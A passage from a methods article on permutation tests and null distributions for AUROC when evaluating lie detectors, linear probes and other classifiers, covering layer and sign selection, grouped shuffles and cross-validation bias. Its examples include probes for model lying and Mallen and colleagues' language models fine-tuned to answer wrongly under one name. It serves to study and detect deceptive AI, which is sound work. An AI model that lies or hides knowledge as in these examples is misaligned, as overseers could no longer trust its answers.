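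A shuffle that changes the data only a little hides part of an effect, so Jonnalagedda and colleagues excluded short shifts from their null for the firm data, where the AUROC was still 0.629 after a shift of two quarters.

Having few possible rearrangements also hides effects, as with the four datasets whose labels could only flip together. Suppose an evaluator has three prompts that elicit lies and two that elicit honest answers, and shuffles the labels by prompt, so that all texts from a prompt share a label. There are only ten ways to assign the labels. A thousand random shuffles produce each assignment about a hundred times, and the histogram has at most ten bars. About a tenth of the shuffles reproduce the real labeling, so p stays near 0.10 at best, even for a perfect detector, and running more shuffles doesn't lower it.

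When every draw in the null equals the observed AUROC, changing `>=` to `>` in the code lowers p from 1 to 1/1001, because no draw is strictly above the observed value. The perfect detector on five prompts also gets 1/1001 under the strict comparison. Rounding can have the same effect, when a recomputed 0.64 comes out smaller than the original in the sixteenth decimal place. Counting draws at least as high as the observed AUROC, with a small tolerance, avoids both problems.

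### Fitting and testing on the same examples

Refitting a detector on thousands of shuffles is slow, so many researchers use the normal approximation instead, calling an AUROC significant if it is more than 1.645 standard deviations above 0.5. The approximation works for a detector whose scores do not depend on the test labels. Lieli and Hsu (2018) show in *Using the area under an estimated ROC curve to test the adequacy of binary predictors* that it fails badly when the researcher fits and tests the detector on the same examples.

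If the features carry no information about the labels, the best possible logistic regression gives every feature a weight of zero, so its score is the same for every example. The failure comes from this constant score, which nobody sees because fitted weights are never exactly zero. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a weight of 0.001 ranks the examples exactly as a weight of 10 does. More data brings the weights closer to zero but doesn't make the ranking any less definite.

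With a single feature, fitting amounts to choosing whether high or low values count as positive. The AUROCs of those two rankings add up to 1, and fitting nearly always selects the one above 0.5 on these examples. In the simplest cases, the null is therefore a bell curve folded at 0.5, with its lower half added to its upper half, and a nominal 5% test rejects 10% of the time. With more features, the fit can match more chance patterns in the data. In Lieli and Hsu's simulations with normally distributed features, the test rejected about 25% of the time with two useless features, 42% with three and 98% with ten. These rates hardly changed between 100 and 5,000 examples.

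Lieli and Hsu's real-data example uses 1,000 borrowers from a German bank. Two yes-or-no facts about the size of the monthly instalments predict whether a borrower is in good standing, with an AUROC of 0.5418 and a standard error of 0.018. This is 2.3 standard errors above chance, which is clearly significant under the normal approximation. After Lieli and Hsu account for the fitting, the 5% threshold is 0.5418, the same as the observed AUROC, so the result is borderline.

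Probes are a more extreme case because they often have more weights than there are texts. A linear probe with little or no regularization can then separate almost any labeling perfectly. If an evaluator refits it on shuffled labels and scores it on the same texts, every draw is 1.0, and so is the real result. The null distribution has collapsed to the maximum score, and the p-value is 1 whether the probe is good or useless.

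Testing on separate examples solves the problem but makes real effects harder to detect. When Lieli and Hsu fitted on half the data and tested on the other half, the normal approximation rejected a true null 5% of the time, as it should. With 300 examples and a moderate real effect, this split detected the effect in 53% of simulations, while a test on all the data with the corrected null detected it in 75%. Two-fold cross-validation, which also swaps the halves and pools the scores, detected it in 64%. Five-fold cross-validation with the usual formula was too conservative, rejecting only 2% of the time when there was no effect.

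Hsu and Lieli (2021) later developed a general theory of error bars for fitted detectors in *Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices*. The theory requires the ideal score to vary between examples, which excludes the hypothesis that AUROC is 0.5, a case they call "very non-standard". Its error bars therefore apply only to detectors already known to carry some signal, and can't be used to test whether a detector carries any.

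### One predictor added to another

Suppose a researcher wants to show that a probe improves detection beyond what text length alone achieves. She fits one logistic regression on length and another on length plus the probe's score, then compares their AUROCs. These models are nested, meaning that the smaller one is the larger one with the probe's weight fixed at zero. The usual test for comparing the AUROCs is DeLong's, which divides their difference by an estimate of its standard error and compares the result with a standard normal distribution.

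If the probe adds nothing, the ideal larger model gives it zero weight, and the two ideal models produce identical scores. The difference between their AUROCs is then zero, with no variation. *Misuse of DeLong test to compare AUCs for nested models* (Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino, 2012) shows that the normal approximation fails as a result. Economists have the same problem when they compare forecasts from nested models. *Novel approach to predictive accuracy testing in nested environments* explains that the difference in squared error and its variance both vanish in the limit, which leaves the standard test statistic undefined.

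In *Comparing ROC Curves Derived From Regression Models*, Seshan, Gonen and Begg (2011) simulated 5,000 datasets of 500 patients in which a new medical marker was useless. DeLong's statistic should have had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but it had a mean of 0.353 and a variance of 0.232. The mean is above zero because fitting usually gives the marker whichever sign raises the AUROC. The variance is too small because the estimated standard error treats patients' scores as independent, although the same fitted weights produced all of them.

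The two errors have opposite effects, and the effect of the second is larger. In the simulations, DeLong's test typically gave a significant result for a useless marker about once in 5,000 times, when a 5% test should do so once in 20. Because the test is so conservative, it is poor at detecting real improvements. In one setting with a useful marker and 500 patients, it detected the improvement 39% of the time, while the Wald test, which divides the marker's fitted weight by its standard error, detected it 91% of the time.

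| Comparison | Ideal score if there is nothing to find | Error of the usual test |
|---|---|---|
| A detector fitted on the test examples, against 0.5 | The same for every example | Rejects too often: 10% with one feature, 98% with ten |
| A fitted model with an added predictor, against the same model without it | The same in both models | Rejects too rarely: about 0.02% |

Lieli and Hsu warn against confusing these cases. A researcher who has heard that DeLong's test is conservative may place more trust in a significant result against 0.5, but the test rejects the null far too easily in that comparison.

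Seshan and colleagues also built a permutation null that works for nested models. They split the new marker into the part the existing predictors explain and a remainder, shuffle only the remainder among patients, add the parts back together and refit both models. This test rejected at close to the intended rate and detected improvements nearly as often as the Wald test, but it offered no advantage, so they recommend the Wald test. Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, add that requiring significance on both the marker's weight and the AUROC difference only makes real improvements harder to find.

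*On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* defends DeLong's test when both models are trained and fixed before an independent test sample arrives. Seshan and colleagues call the test invalid even then, although its error rates in their simulations were between 2% and 9%. The disagreement seems to come from different null hypotheses. A useless marker gets a small accidental weight in training, which adds noise to the larger model's scores and makes it slightly worse than the smaller one. The two AUROCs can therefore differ even when the marker is useless. DeLong's test addresses whether the AUROCs are equal, which is the relevant question for a researcher choosing between two finished detectors.

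### Signs of collapse

With 50 examples per class, distinct scores and 1,000 unrestricted label shuffles, the draws from a healthy null should range from roughly 0.31 to 0.69 and take several hundred different values. The table lists departures from this pattern that point to a particular fault.

| What the null draws look like | Probable fault |
|---|---|
| A spike at exactly 0.5 | The shuffled condition gives constant or nearly constant scores |
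| A few separate bars | Few untied scores, or few distinct rearrangements |
| Every draw equal to the observed AUROC | The shuffle never separates scores from labels |
| Every draw at or near 1.0 | The evaluator refitted the detector and scored it on the same examples |
| A "±" that halves when the number of shuffles quadruples | It is the standard error of the mean |

A reader who has only the minimum and maximum of the null can still estimate its standard deviation. A thousand draws from a normal distribution span about 6.5 standard deviations, so a reported range of 0.48 to 0.52 implies a standard deviation of about 0.006, a tenth of what it should be for 50 examples per class. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* makes this estimate unnecessary by storing the null's mean, standard deviation and lower-tail probability with each observed AUROC. The lower-tail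 probability shows when the null lies above the observed value.

Identical p-values across detectors can also be a sign of a collapsed null. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), which probes the filters that screen requests to AI systems, uses 200 null draws, so no p-value can be below 1/201, or about 0.005. A p-value at that floor means only that no draw reached the observed AUROC, and should not be read as an estimate of the true p-value. Strong detectors are expected to reach the floor, but if detectors with AUROCs of 0.53, 0.61 and 0.90 on 50 examples per class all have p = 0.005, the null is almost certainly too narrow. Freely shuffling the labels would give the detector with an AUROC of 0.53 a p-value of about 0.30.

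## Choosing the unit to shuffle when examples come in groups

A null distribution can match the standard deviation given by the formula and still be far too narrow, because the formula assumes that examples are labeled independently. Examples that share a prompt, person or document often have the same label and similar scores, so they provide less information than the same number of independent examples.

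### Fifty replies to one scenario

Suppose a researcher tests a lie detector on replies to 20 scenarios, ten that lead a language model to lie and ten that lead it to answer honestly. She samples 50 replies to each, for a total of 500 lies and 500 honest replies. In the extreme case, the detector responds only to the scenario, so all 50 replies to a scenario get the same score. Its AUROC is 0.62, because the lying scenario scores higher than the honest one in 62 of the 100 possible pairs.

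All 50 replies to a scenario have the same label, so differences between scenarios affect the AUROC. If the researcher shuffles the labels of the 1,000 replies individually, each scenario gets about 25 "lie" labels and 25 "honest" ones, and those differences cancel out. The resulting null has a standard deviation of 0.018, which puts 0.62 at 6.6 standard deviations above chance. If the researcher shuffles the labels of the 20 scenarios instead, so that all replies to a scenario still share a label, the standard deviation is 0.132, the same as for 20 single examples. An AUROC of 0.62 is then 0.9 standard deviations above chance, and a worthless detector does at least that well about one time in five.

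Sampling more replies makes the mistake worse. With 200 replies per scenario, a score of 0.62 would be 13 standard deviations above chance under the reply-level shuffle, although the researcher would have learned nothing new about the detector. With 64 scenarios and only one reply to each, 0.62 would just pass the 5% threshold.

Replies to a real scenario don't all score alike, but even a weak correlation between their scores matters when there are many replies. If each scenario has m replies, and the ranks of two replies to the same scenario have correlation ρ, the correct standard deviation is roughly √(1 + (m − 1)ρ) times the one from shuffling replies.

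| Correlation within a scenario | SD of AUROC under the null | Distance of 0.62 from chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | 6.6 SD |
| 0.05 | 0.034 | 3.5 SD |
| 0.1 | 0.044 | 2.7 SD |
| 0.5 | 0.093 | 1.3 SD |
| 1 | 0.132 | 0.9 SD |

The researcher doesn't need to estimate ρ, because a shuffle of whole scenarios keeps whatever correlation the replies have.

### What received the label

The unit to shuffle is whatever received the label. If the researcher chose which scenarios would lead the model to lie, the shuffle has to move labels between whole scenarios. When annotators judged each reply separately, one scenario can contain both lies and honest answers, and the shuffle moves labels between replies. It usually does this within a scenario, so that a scenario with many lies still has many in every null draw.

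In *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles*, Mozaffari and Nadi chose which unit to shuffle for each of thirteen classification problems about eye movements. Five of these problems show how much the choice can vary within one study.

| Problem | What received the label | What the shuffle moves | Where it can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native or non-native reader | A person | All of a person's trials together | Anywhere in the sample |
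| Passage understood or not | A passage, including all its pages | All of a passage's pages together | Within one person |
| Reading or watching a video | A trial | A trial | Within one person |
| First or second half of a recording | Half a recording | Half a recording | Within one recording |
| Correct or incorrect answer about a computer program | An answer | An answer | Among answers about the same program |

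Once the evaluator has chosen the unit, she should count the distinct rearrangements. Twenty scenarios with ten in each class allow 184,756, which is plenty. Eight with four in each class allow 70, so p can't go below 0.014, and six with three in each class allow only 20. If most scenarios are much smaller, one with 500 replies can dominate the AUROC. Averaging the scores within each scenario and computing the AUROC from the averages gives every scenario equal weight.

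Matched pairs need a different shuffle. Suppose each of 50 scenarios produces one lie and one honest reply, and the detector scores the lie higher in all 50 pairs, but the scenario affects the score far more than honesty does. There are 2,450 comparisons between a lie and an honest reply from different scenarios. The scenarios determine which reply scores higher in these comparisons, so the lie scores higher in exactly half of them. The AUROC is therefore (1,225 + 50)/2,500, or 0.51.

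Freely shuffling the labels gives this detector a p-value of about 0.43. Swapping the labels within each pair, with probability one half, gives a null with a standard deviation of 0.0014, and only one of the 2⁵⁰ possible combinations of swaps does as well as the real labels. Although this null is forty times narrower than the formula predicts, it is the correct one because the researcher assigned one label of each kind to every scenario. The low AUROC also shows that a single threshold for all scenarios would hardly separate lies from honest replies, so the detector is useful only for comparing two replies to the same scenario.

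### Recognising the person instead of the disease

Shuffling whole scenarios widened the null distribution but left its centre at 0.5, because the lie detector was fixed in advance. The centre can move too if the researcher retrains the detector after each shuffle and the same people appear in the training and test data.

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017) studied this problem in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, using phone recordings of people with and without Parkinson's disease. Classifiers trained on such recordings do much better when each person's recordings are in both the training and test data. Researchers had disagreed about whether this happens because the classifiers recognise people or because splitting by person leaves the classifier with too few kinds of people to learn from.

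Suppose a classifier can recognise voices. It learns from the training recordings that a certain speaker is a patient, then labels that speaker's test recordings correctly without having learned anything about the disease. It would do equally well with a false label, as long as all of that speaker's recordings had the same one. The choice between shuffling labels by speaker and by recording therefore determines whether the null distribution reflects this ability.

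| Unit of shuffling | What the shuffle destroys | What a result above the null supports |
|---|---|---|
| A recording | The links from the label to the disease and to the person | The classifier recognises the disease, the people or both |
| A person, with all recordings | The link from the label to the disease | The classifier recognises the disease |

The first sample had 11 patients and 11 controls, all men and matched by age, who each made at least 100 recordings over six months. Chaibub Neto and colleagues trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) on 13 voice features from half the recordings, and the AUROC was 0.952. When they shuffled labels person by person and retrained, the median AUROC was 0.954 and p was 0.58, so the classifier had apparently learned to tell the 22 men apart. Shuffling single recordings would have placed 0.952 at least 26 standard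 deviations above chance, by the formula.

Features of how people tapped the screen did better. When the training and test data included recordings of the same people, p was 0.014 against the person-level null. With different people in training and testing, p was 0.055, and the null was centred near 0.5 because recognising people from the training data doesn't help to classify new people.

A lack of training data can't explain why the voice classifier scored 0.954 on meaningless labels. But Chaibub Neto and colleagues did find signs that the tapping classifier had too little training data. The tapping p-values fell in larger samples of up to 290 people, especially when the training and test sets contained different people. The voice AUROCs fell as the number of people grew, presumably because more people are harder to tell apart. Even with 240 people, none of 30 random splits gave a voice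 p-value below 0.05.

In one of their simulations, similarity between successive recordings of the same person was enough to produce this effect. The twenty simulated people had no disease signal, but splitting by recording gave a respectable-looking AUROC of 0.80, only slightly above the person-level null's median of 0.77 (p = 0.30). Splitting by person gave an AUROC of 0.57.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues tested directly whether classifiers were recognizing people, using the median of the person-level null as their statistic. They compared it with the medians from 1,000 random scrambles of which recording belonged to which person. Each scramble required 300 label shuffles, so they had to train 300,000 classifiers. They also offer a shortcut that compares the median with the formula's null for a single AUROC. The shortcut is conservative because a median of many shuffles varies far less than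 a single AUROC. In one simulation, the median was 0.55 and none of the 1,000 scrambles gave a median that high, but the shortcut's p-value was 0.16.

They recommend splitting by person if the test detects recognition, and consider a split by recording safe if it doesn't. It seems better to split by person from the start, because in their simulations recognition was absent only when all recordings from all people came from the same distribution, which is unlikely with real recordings. A probe has the same problem when a researcher trains it on some replies to a scenario and tests it on other replies to the same scenario.

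### One label and two computer programs

Splitting by person doesn't remove every shared influence, because different people may look at the same material. Mozaffari and Nadi trained linear classifiers on descriptors, numerical summaries of the path a person's eyes take, and always held out all of a person's trials together. In one dataset, programmers read two short programs, Rectangle and Vehicle, and answered a question about each. The classifiers predicted whether each answer was correct.

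Dispersion, a descriptor that measures only the extent and shape of the area someone's gaze covers, had an AUROC of 0.716. But 92 of 133 answers about the program Rectangle were correct, while 106 of 138 answers about Vehicle were incorrect, so a detector that used only the program's identity would have an AUROC of 0.73. Shuffling answers within each program leaves these proportions unchanged, which is why the null for dispersion was centred on 0.71 (p = 0.38).

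Mozaffari and Nadi checked this explanation in two other ways. When they compared correct and incorrect trials only within the same program, dispersion had an AUROC of 0.490. They also replaced each trial's eye movements with random points spread evenly over the rectangle enclosing the program's code. Dispersion then separated the two programs perfectly, compared with an AUROC of 0.957 for real eye movements, so the layout of the code is enough to produce the difference.

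A second descriptor, which summarizes which cells of a regular grid received attention, complicates this account slightly. Its AUROC was 0.664, above a null centred on 0.566 (p = 0.003). Among trials on the same program, its AUROC was 0.577, with p = 0.042 before correcting for the ten descriptors tried. Mozaffari and Nadi treat this as a lead, which seems right, since the two programs had only 133 and 138 trials and a weak signal could easily go undetected.

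Another dataset, where the task was to predict whether people had understood a passage, also had a null centred above 0.5. The shuffle moved outcomes only among passages read by the same person, so each person kept the same number of well-understood passages. Some descriptors had null means as high as 0.62. One descriptor had an AUROC of 0.587, which looks modestly successful compared with 0.5, but 99% of its null draws were at least as high. Mozaffari and Nadi could not explain why the observed values were so low relative to their nulls and drew no conclusion from this task.

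Mozaffari and Nadi also shuffled a smaller unit, the fixations (the points where the eyes rest) within each trial. They wanted to know which properties of a scanpath a classifier needs, but the result also shows why scrambled input can be a poor chance baseline. A classifier using the average length of a fixation and the average distance between consecutive fixations separated people watching a video from people playing a game with an AUROC of 0.886. When they scrambled the order and retrained the classifier, the AUROC rose to 1.000. In a scrambled trial, the average distance between consecutive fixations estimates the average distance between any two fixations. This measures how widely the gaze spreads, which separates the two activities perfectly.

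To check that the increase was real, they built separate label-shuffled nulls for the original AUROC, the scrambled AUROC and their difference. All three observed values were outside their nulls. Throughout the study, they interpreted the effect of a change only if the original AUROC exceeded its own null. Of 565 estimated effects, 95 had intervals that excluded zero, and this requirement removed six of them.

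### How pooling pushes chance below 0.5

Cross-validation can shift the centre of the null distribution even when no person appears in both training and test data. For each fold, the evaluator trains a separate classifier on the other folds. The pooled AUROC ranks the scores from all these classifiers together, while the within-fold AUROC compares only positives and negatives from the same fold.

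Suppose 20 positives and 20 negatives have features unrelated to their labels, and we split them into two folds. Fold A happens to have 12 positives and 8 negatives, so fold B has 8 positives and 12 negatives. A classifier without useful features tends to predict the share of positives in its training data. The classifier trained on fold B therefore gives every example in fold A a score of 0.4, and the classifier trained on fold A gives every example in fold B a score of 0.6.

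Most positives now have the low score and most negatives have the high one, because each positive in the test fold leaves one fewer in the training data. Among the 400 pairs, the positive scores higher in 64, ties in 192 and scores lower in 144, so the pooled AUROC is 0.40. Within each fold, every pair ties, so the AUROC is 0.5.

*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) explains that the effect is strongest when each fold contains one example. With 50 examples per class, holding out a positive leaves 49 positives among the 99 training examples, and holding out a negative leaves 50. A classifier that predicts the average training label therefore gives every positive 0.495 and every negative 0.505, so its AUROC is 0. A detector that reverses these predictions has an AUROC of 1.0 on any dataset, even though it uses no features.

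Ordinary classifiers are less extreme, but Austin and colleagues found that logistic regression on purely random data had a mean AUROC of 0.23. Random forests and a nearest-neighbour method averaged 0.48, because their predictions don't stay as close to the training average. On 49 real datasets, the median AUROC of logistic regression was 0.74 with ordinary leave-one-out cross-validation and 0.81 after a correction. The correction keeps the training average constant by removing one random training example from the opposite class to the held-out example. In four analyses of published medical predictors, it raised the AUROC by only 0.005 to 0.021, since classifiers with a strong signal depend less on the training average.

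Larger folds reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. In simulations with no signal and ten folds, Mozaffari and Nadi found mean pooled AUROCs of 0.43 to 0.44 when each person had one label and the folds were not balanced by class. With unequal classes, the mean was 0.39. On real data from 66 native and 29 non-native readers, the pooled null was centred on 0.41. Giving every fold a similar mix of classes raised the centre to between 0.48 and 0.49, and also computing AUROC within each fold raised it to about 0.50.

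A fixed baseline of 0.5 can therefore mislead in either direction. If the null is centred on 0.41, an AUROC of 0.50 is 0.09 above chance, but an evaluator who compares it with 0.5 may dismiss a detector that has some signal. Dispersion had an AUROC of 0.71 for telling correct answers from incorrect ones across both programs, but this was no better than chance. A null centred below 0.5 can also produce a false success if someone flips the detector's sign, because the 0.23 that logistic regression gets on random data then becomes 0.77.

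Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole cross-validation normally centres the null correctly, but the shuffled runs need the same kind of folds as the real run. If the evaluator reuses folds balanced for the real labels, the null draws fall below 0.5 but the real result isn't lowered in the same way, so a worthless detector looks better than chance. This probably explains why the null for the depression data was centred too low until every shuffle had new folds.

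The within-fold AUROC avoids most of this, but it uses fewer pairs and is undefined for leave-one-out cross-validation, where no fold contains both a positive and a negative. With balanced folds, the choice of metric made little difference in Mozaffari and Nadi. Of 116 combinations of problem and descriptor, 61 were significant under each metric, and only two were significant under one but not the other.

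The two precautions do not account for every low result. In a comparison of 65 expert and novice programmers, one descriptor had a within-fold AUROC of 0.26, although its null was centred near 0.5. Only 0.7% of null draws were that low, and Mozaffari and Nadi found no mechanism that would explain it. But they tested 116 combinations, and about one value that low would be expected by chance, so the result is weak evidence that flipping the detector's scores would make it work.

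### Data in order

Sensor readings and token-by-token scores often have no natural groups to shuffle. Each value resembles its neighbours, so shuffling single points makes the null too narrow, as it did for the speech envelopes. A circular shift instead slides one series along the other by some number of steps and moves the values that run past the end to the beginning. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) describes this as a permutation test restricted to rearrangements that preserve dependence over time.

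A series of L points has L circular shifts, including the one that changes nothing, so p can't go below 1/L. *fastC-GC and fastC-GC* (2026) adds that trying every shift doesn't by itself make the test valid. The shifts must also leave the probability of the data unchanged under the null hypothesis. A steady trend would violate this condition because wrapping the end of the series around to the start creates a jump.

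Short shifts leave the two series almost aligned, so the firm-data nulls excluded them. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* reports that, in the speech data, circular shifts produced a broad null with a mean above zero and a second bump at high correlations.

Excluding short shifts doesn't make the remaining ones independent of each other. If values in a series of 1,000 points stay correlated for about 50 steps, neighbouring shifts give nearly the same result, and the series provides only about 20 separate draws. Using only shifts that are multiples of 50 leaves out the short shifts and keeps p from falling below 1/20, which is about the smallest value that 20 draws can support.

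Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, avoids wrapping by sliding one series up to N steps in each direction and comparing a segment of the two. Only the shifted series must be stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time, but the threshold for significance is stricter. With N = 99, the unshifted value must be among the top 5 of 199 to be significant at the 5% level, while an ordinary test would accept about the top 10. Neither method can make up for a recording that is too short. For speech, *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations* puts the practical minimum for circular shifts at a few minutes.

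## Repeating the fitting, layer choice and sign choice in every shuffle

A shuffle that moves the right unit can still set the chance level too low if it leaves out steps that used the labels. Researchers usually train a probe on every layer, keep the one with the best AUROC, and flip its scores if high values turn out to mark the negatives. Together, these steps can raise a useless detector's AUROC by luck, so every shuffle has to repeat them.

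### How far a free choice lifts chance

Flipping the sign whenever a detector scores below 0.5 folds the lower half of the null distribution onto the upper half, so a detector that is no better than chance averages 0.546 with 50 examples per class. A normal variable lies on average 0.80 standard deviations from its mean. The standard deviation here is 0.058, so the average rises above 0.5 by 0.80 × 0.058, or 0.046.

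Choosing among layers has a larger effect. Suppose the model has 32 layers and a worthless probe's AUROC varies independently across them. The highest of 32 independent normal draws lies on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, which gives an AUROC of 0.62. Choosing the sign as well is almost the same as taking the best of 64 draws.

| Choices made with the labels | Mean AUROC under the null | Passed by chance 1 time in 20 |
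|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.595 |
| Sign | 0.546 | 0.614 |
| Best of 32 independent layers | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Sign and best of 32 independent layers | 0.64 | 0.68 |

A probe with an AUROC of 0.65 has a p-value of 0.005 against the plain null. But if the researcher chose the probe's layer and sign by looking at the test labels, an uninformative probe would score at least that high about 27% of the time.

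The usual mistake is to pick the best layer with the real labels and then run the shuffles at that layer only. The null is then centred on 0.5 with the spread the formula predicts, so nothing in the histogram looks wrong. Choosing a token position, prompt template or training seed by its test AUROC has the same effect as choosing a layer.

### Neighbouring layers share their luck

A probe tested on 32 layers gets fewer than 32 independent chances, because neighbouring layers hold similar activations. Each layer of a transformer adds an update to the vector it receives, so a labeling that happens to suit layer 15 will usually suit layer 16 too. If the AUROCs of every pair of layers had a correlation of 0.5 under the null, the best of 32 would average 0.585, compared with 0.62 for independent layers. With a correlation of 0.9, it would average 0.538. In real models the correlation falls with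 the distance between layers, so the number of layers alone doesn't determine where the null should be centred.

Shuffling can account for the correlation between layers if, for each null draw, the evaluator shuffles the labels once, uses them at every layer, and keeps the highest AUROC, as *Unread or Unenforced?* does over a grid of 64 cells. If she reshuffles the labels separately for each layer, she makes the layers independent, which moves the null up towards 0.62 and causes probes with a real but modest signal to fail.

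The medical question-answering probes in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* show the effect in real activations. With shuffled labels, the probes averaged 0.488 over all layers, while the best layer in each of the 16 combinations of model and writing style averaged 0.557. Choosing the best layer therefore added about 0.07. In one combination, even the best layer reached only 0.497, which would be very unlikely if the layers were independent.

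Shuffling separately for each layer causes the opposite error when a rule depends on runs of layers. In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) studied how deep in a protein-structure model a probe can first identify the parts of a protein that bind other molecules. An obvious rule is to report where the probe first beats its null threshold in three consecutive layers. If layers were independent, three given layers would all pass a 5% threshold by chance once in 8,000 times, and a 48-layer model with no signal would trigger the rule about 0.6% of the time.

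Rahimimovassagh and colleagues permuted the labels within each protein, kept each permutation fixed across all 48 layers, and refitted the probe at every layer. The three-layer rule then fired on 12% to 17% of the null curves. A five-layer rule fired on 4% to 7%, close to the intended 5%. To keep this count honest, they compared each null curve with thresholds computed from the other null curves, because a curve that helped to raise a threshold is less likely to pass it. In synthetic data with strongly correlated layers and a weak signal that began at stage 20 of 65, the three-layer rule reported stage 1. (Their metric is the area under the precision-recall curve, but the reasoning doesn't depend on it.)

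Taking the maximum inside each shuffle corrects only for the choice of layer. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), a probe's best AUROC over layers 8 to 28 was 0.94 for the contrast of interest and 0.98 for a matched control. Both had a p-value of 0.0005, the smallest the test could give. The paper does not count these results as evidence of a signal, because arbitrary directions also produced high AUROCs at many layers.

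### Contrast-consistent search and the free sign

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a direction in activation space that tracks truth, without using truth labels. It fits a linear probe so that the probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to about one. A further term in the objective keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement. A probe that is wrong about every statement meets these conditions as well as one that is right about every statement, so researchers need labels to decide which end of the direction means "true". In the original procedure, they could swap all the predictions if test accuracy was below 50%.

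Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, credit Roger with discovering that some probes with random weights do well because of this step alone. In 2023, Roger tested untrained CCS probes with random starting weights, allowed the same swap, and found accuracy well above 50%. Trained CCS probes still did better than lucky random ones, so the method was finding something, though much less than a comparison with 50% had suggested.

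The swap can't have produced this result from noise alone, because with 500 examples per class it raises an uninformative probe's average AUROC only to about 0.515. Random directions must have carried real information about truth in those datasets. A direction and its opposite are equally likely to be drawn, so without the swap the average would have been 50%. The swap raised the average by reversing every direction that scored below 50%.

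Mallen and colleagues built this into a baseline. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did, then tested whether probes could still find the correct answer in Bob's prompts. For the baseline, they drew ten million random probes, set each one's sign on Alice's easy questions, and measured its AUROC on Bob's hard questions. Because the test labels aren't used to set the sign, choosing it doesn't raise an uninformative probe's AUROC above 0.5 on average. A random probe that scores well has to lie along a direction that tracks correctness the same way in both settings. Mallen and colleagues concluded that reasonably good directions of this kind are "somewhat common", as are directions that track Bob's wrong answers.

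They also chose the layer on source data, taking the earliest one whose validation AUROC had at least 95% of the best layer's margin over 0.5. If the best layer has 0.90, for example, they take the earliest layer with at least 0.88. In one experiment they did use correct answers to set the sign, after training CCS on all the examples, including Bob's. Even with the right sign, the probe's direction was poor, and CCS closed 15% of the gap between an untruthful and a truthful probe, compared with 54% when they trained it and set its sign on Alice's easy questions.

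A researcher who sets the sign on separate data can get it wrong when the signal is weak. With a true AUROC of 0.55 and 50 validation examples per class, this happens about one time in five, and the test AUROC then averages 0.45. That risk seems acceptable, since a detector isn't much use in practice if nobody can establish its sign in advance.

### "Effective" AUROC

Reporting flipped values is still a convention. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, reports the "effective AUROC", the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC. This makes no difference to the trained probes, which have a natural sign and reach about 0.98. It raises the scores of baselines such as a random direction, which Llorente-Saguer flips whenever the AUROC on the evaluation set is below 0.5. Llorente-Saguer chooses the layer on a separate validation set.

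The evaluation set has 670 harmful and 750 benign prompts. With a set this size, a score unrelated to harmfulness has a mean AUROC of 0.512 if its sign is flipped whenever the AUROC falls below 0.5, and one in twenty such scores exceeds 0.530. A single random direction had an AUROC between 0.542 and 0.741 across the 12 models, so flipping alone explains little of its above-chance performance.

The convention distorts error bars even more. One baseline uses perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a model finds a text. For one version of Llama-3.2, its effective AUROC is 0.515, with a 95% interval from 0.501 to 0.542. An effective AUROC is never below 0.5, and if the software also flips every resample, the interval will nearly always start just above 0.5. A reader who checks whether the interval contains 0.5 will then conclude that the baseline beats chance, even if it doesn't. Under the folded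 null, a worthless score reaches 0.515 about one time in three. Four of the baseline intervals in that study begin at exactly 0.501. Reporting the raw AUROC, even if it is 0.42, avoids the problem and shows which way the scores pointed.

### Why the shuffle has to refit the probe

Many researchers estimate the uncertainty of an AUROC by resampling the test texts with replacement a thousand times, computing the same fitted probe's AUROC on each resample, and taking the spread of the results. This spread shows how much that probe's AUROC depends on which texts were in the test set. It omits the variation due to the training sample, since a different sample would have given a different probe with a different AUROC.

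Suppose the test items and the fitting each contribute a standard deviation of 0.03. If the two sources are independent, the total standard deviation is 0.042. A 5% threshold based on the test items alone then accepts about 12% of results that are due to chance.

Holding the probe fixed is valid if it was finished before the test set was used. Refitting is necessary when the claim is about the training method, or when cross-validation uses every example for both fitting and testing.

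*Excess Separability* measured the difference for cross-validated probes. The protocol trains a probe at every layer to separate suspect benchmark questions from reference questions the model is believed not to have seen. It then combines the layers' accuracies using weights fixed in advance that sum to zero. The result therefore depends on how accuracy changes with depth, and nobody has to pick a best layer. The protocol then subtracts the same quantity computed between two halves of the reference set.

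Both methods were tested at a nominal 5% false positive rate on simulated activations with no memorisation. Resampling items with the probe held fixed gave false positives in 3.0% to 8.7% of simulations, depending on the setting, while permuting labels and refitting gave them in 2.0% to 2.5%. The study describes 40 to 60 simulations per setting, so 8.7% is only about four or five false positives. The difference is in the expected direction, but the case for refitting rests more on the argument above than on these figures.

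The baseline also has to be estimated from as many items as the main comparison. In one of the two simulators, using half as many produced false alarms 21.7% of the time, compared with 6.7% when the numbers were equal. The other simulator showed no difference.

### A shortcut for linear probes

Refitting a probe thousands of times at every layer can take hours. *Excess Separability* avoids this by using ridge regression, which fits labels coded as +1 and −1 and penalizes the squared size of the weights. If X holds the training activations, y the training labels and λ the strength of the penalty, the score of a held-out example x is

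score = x (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀ y.

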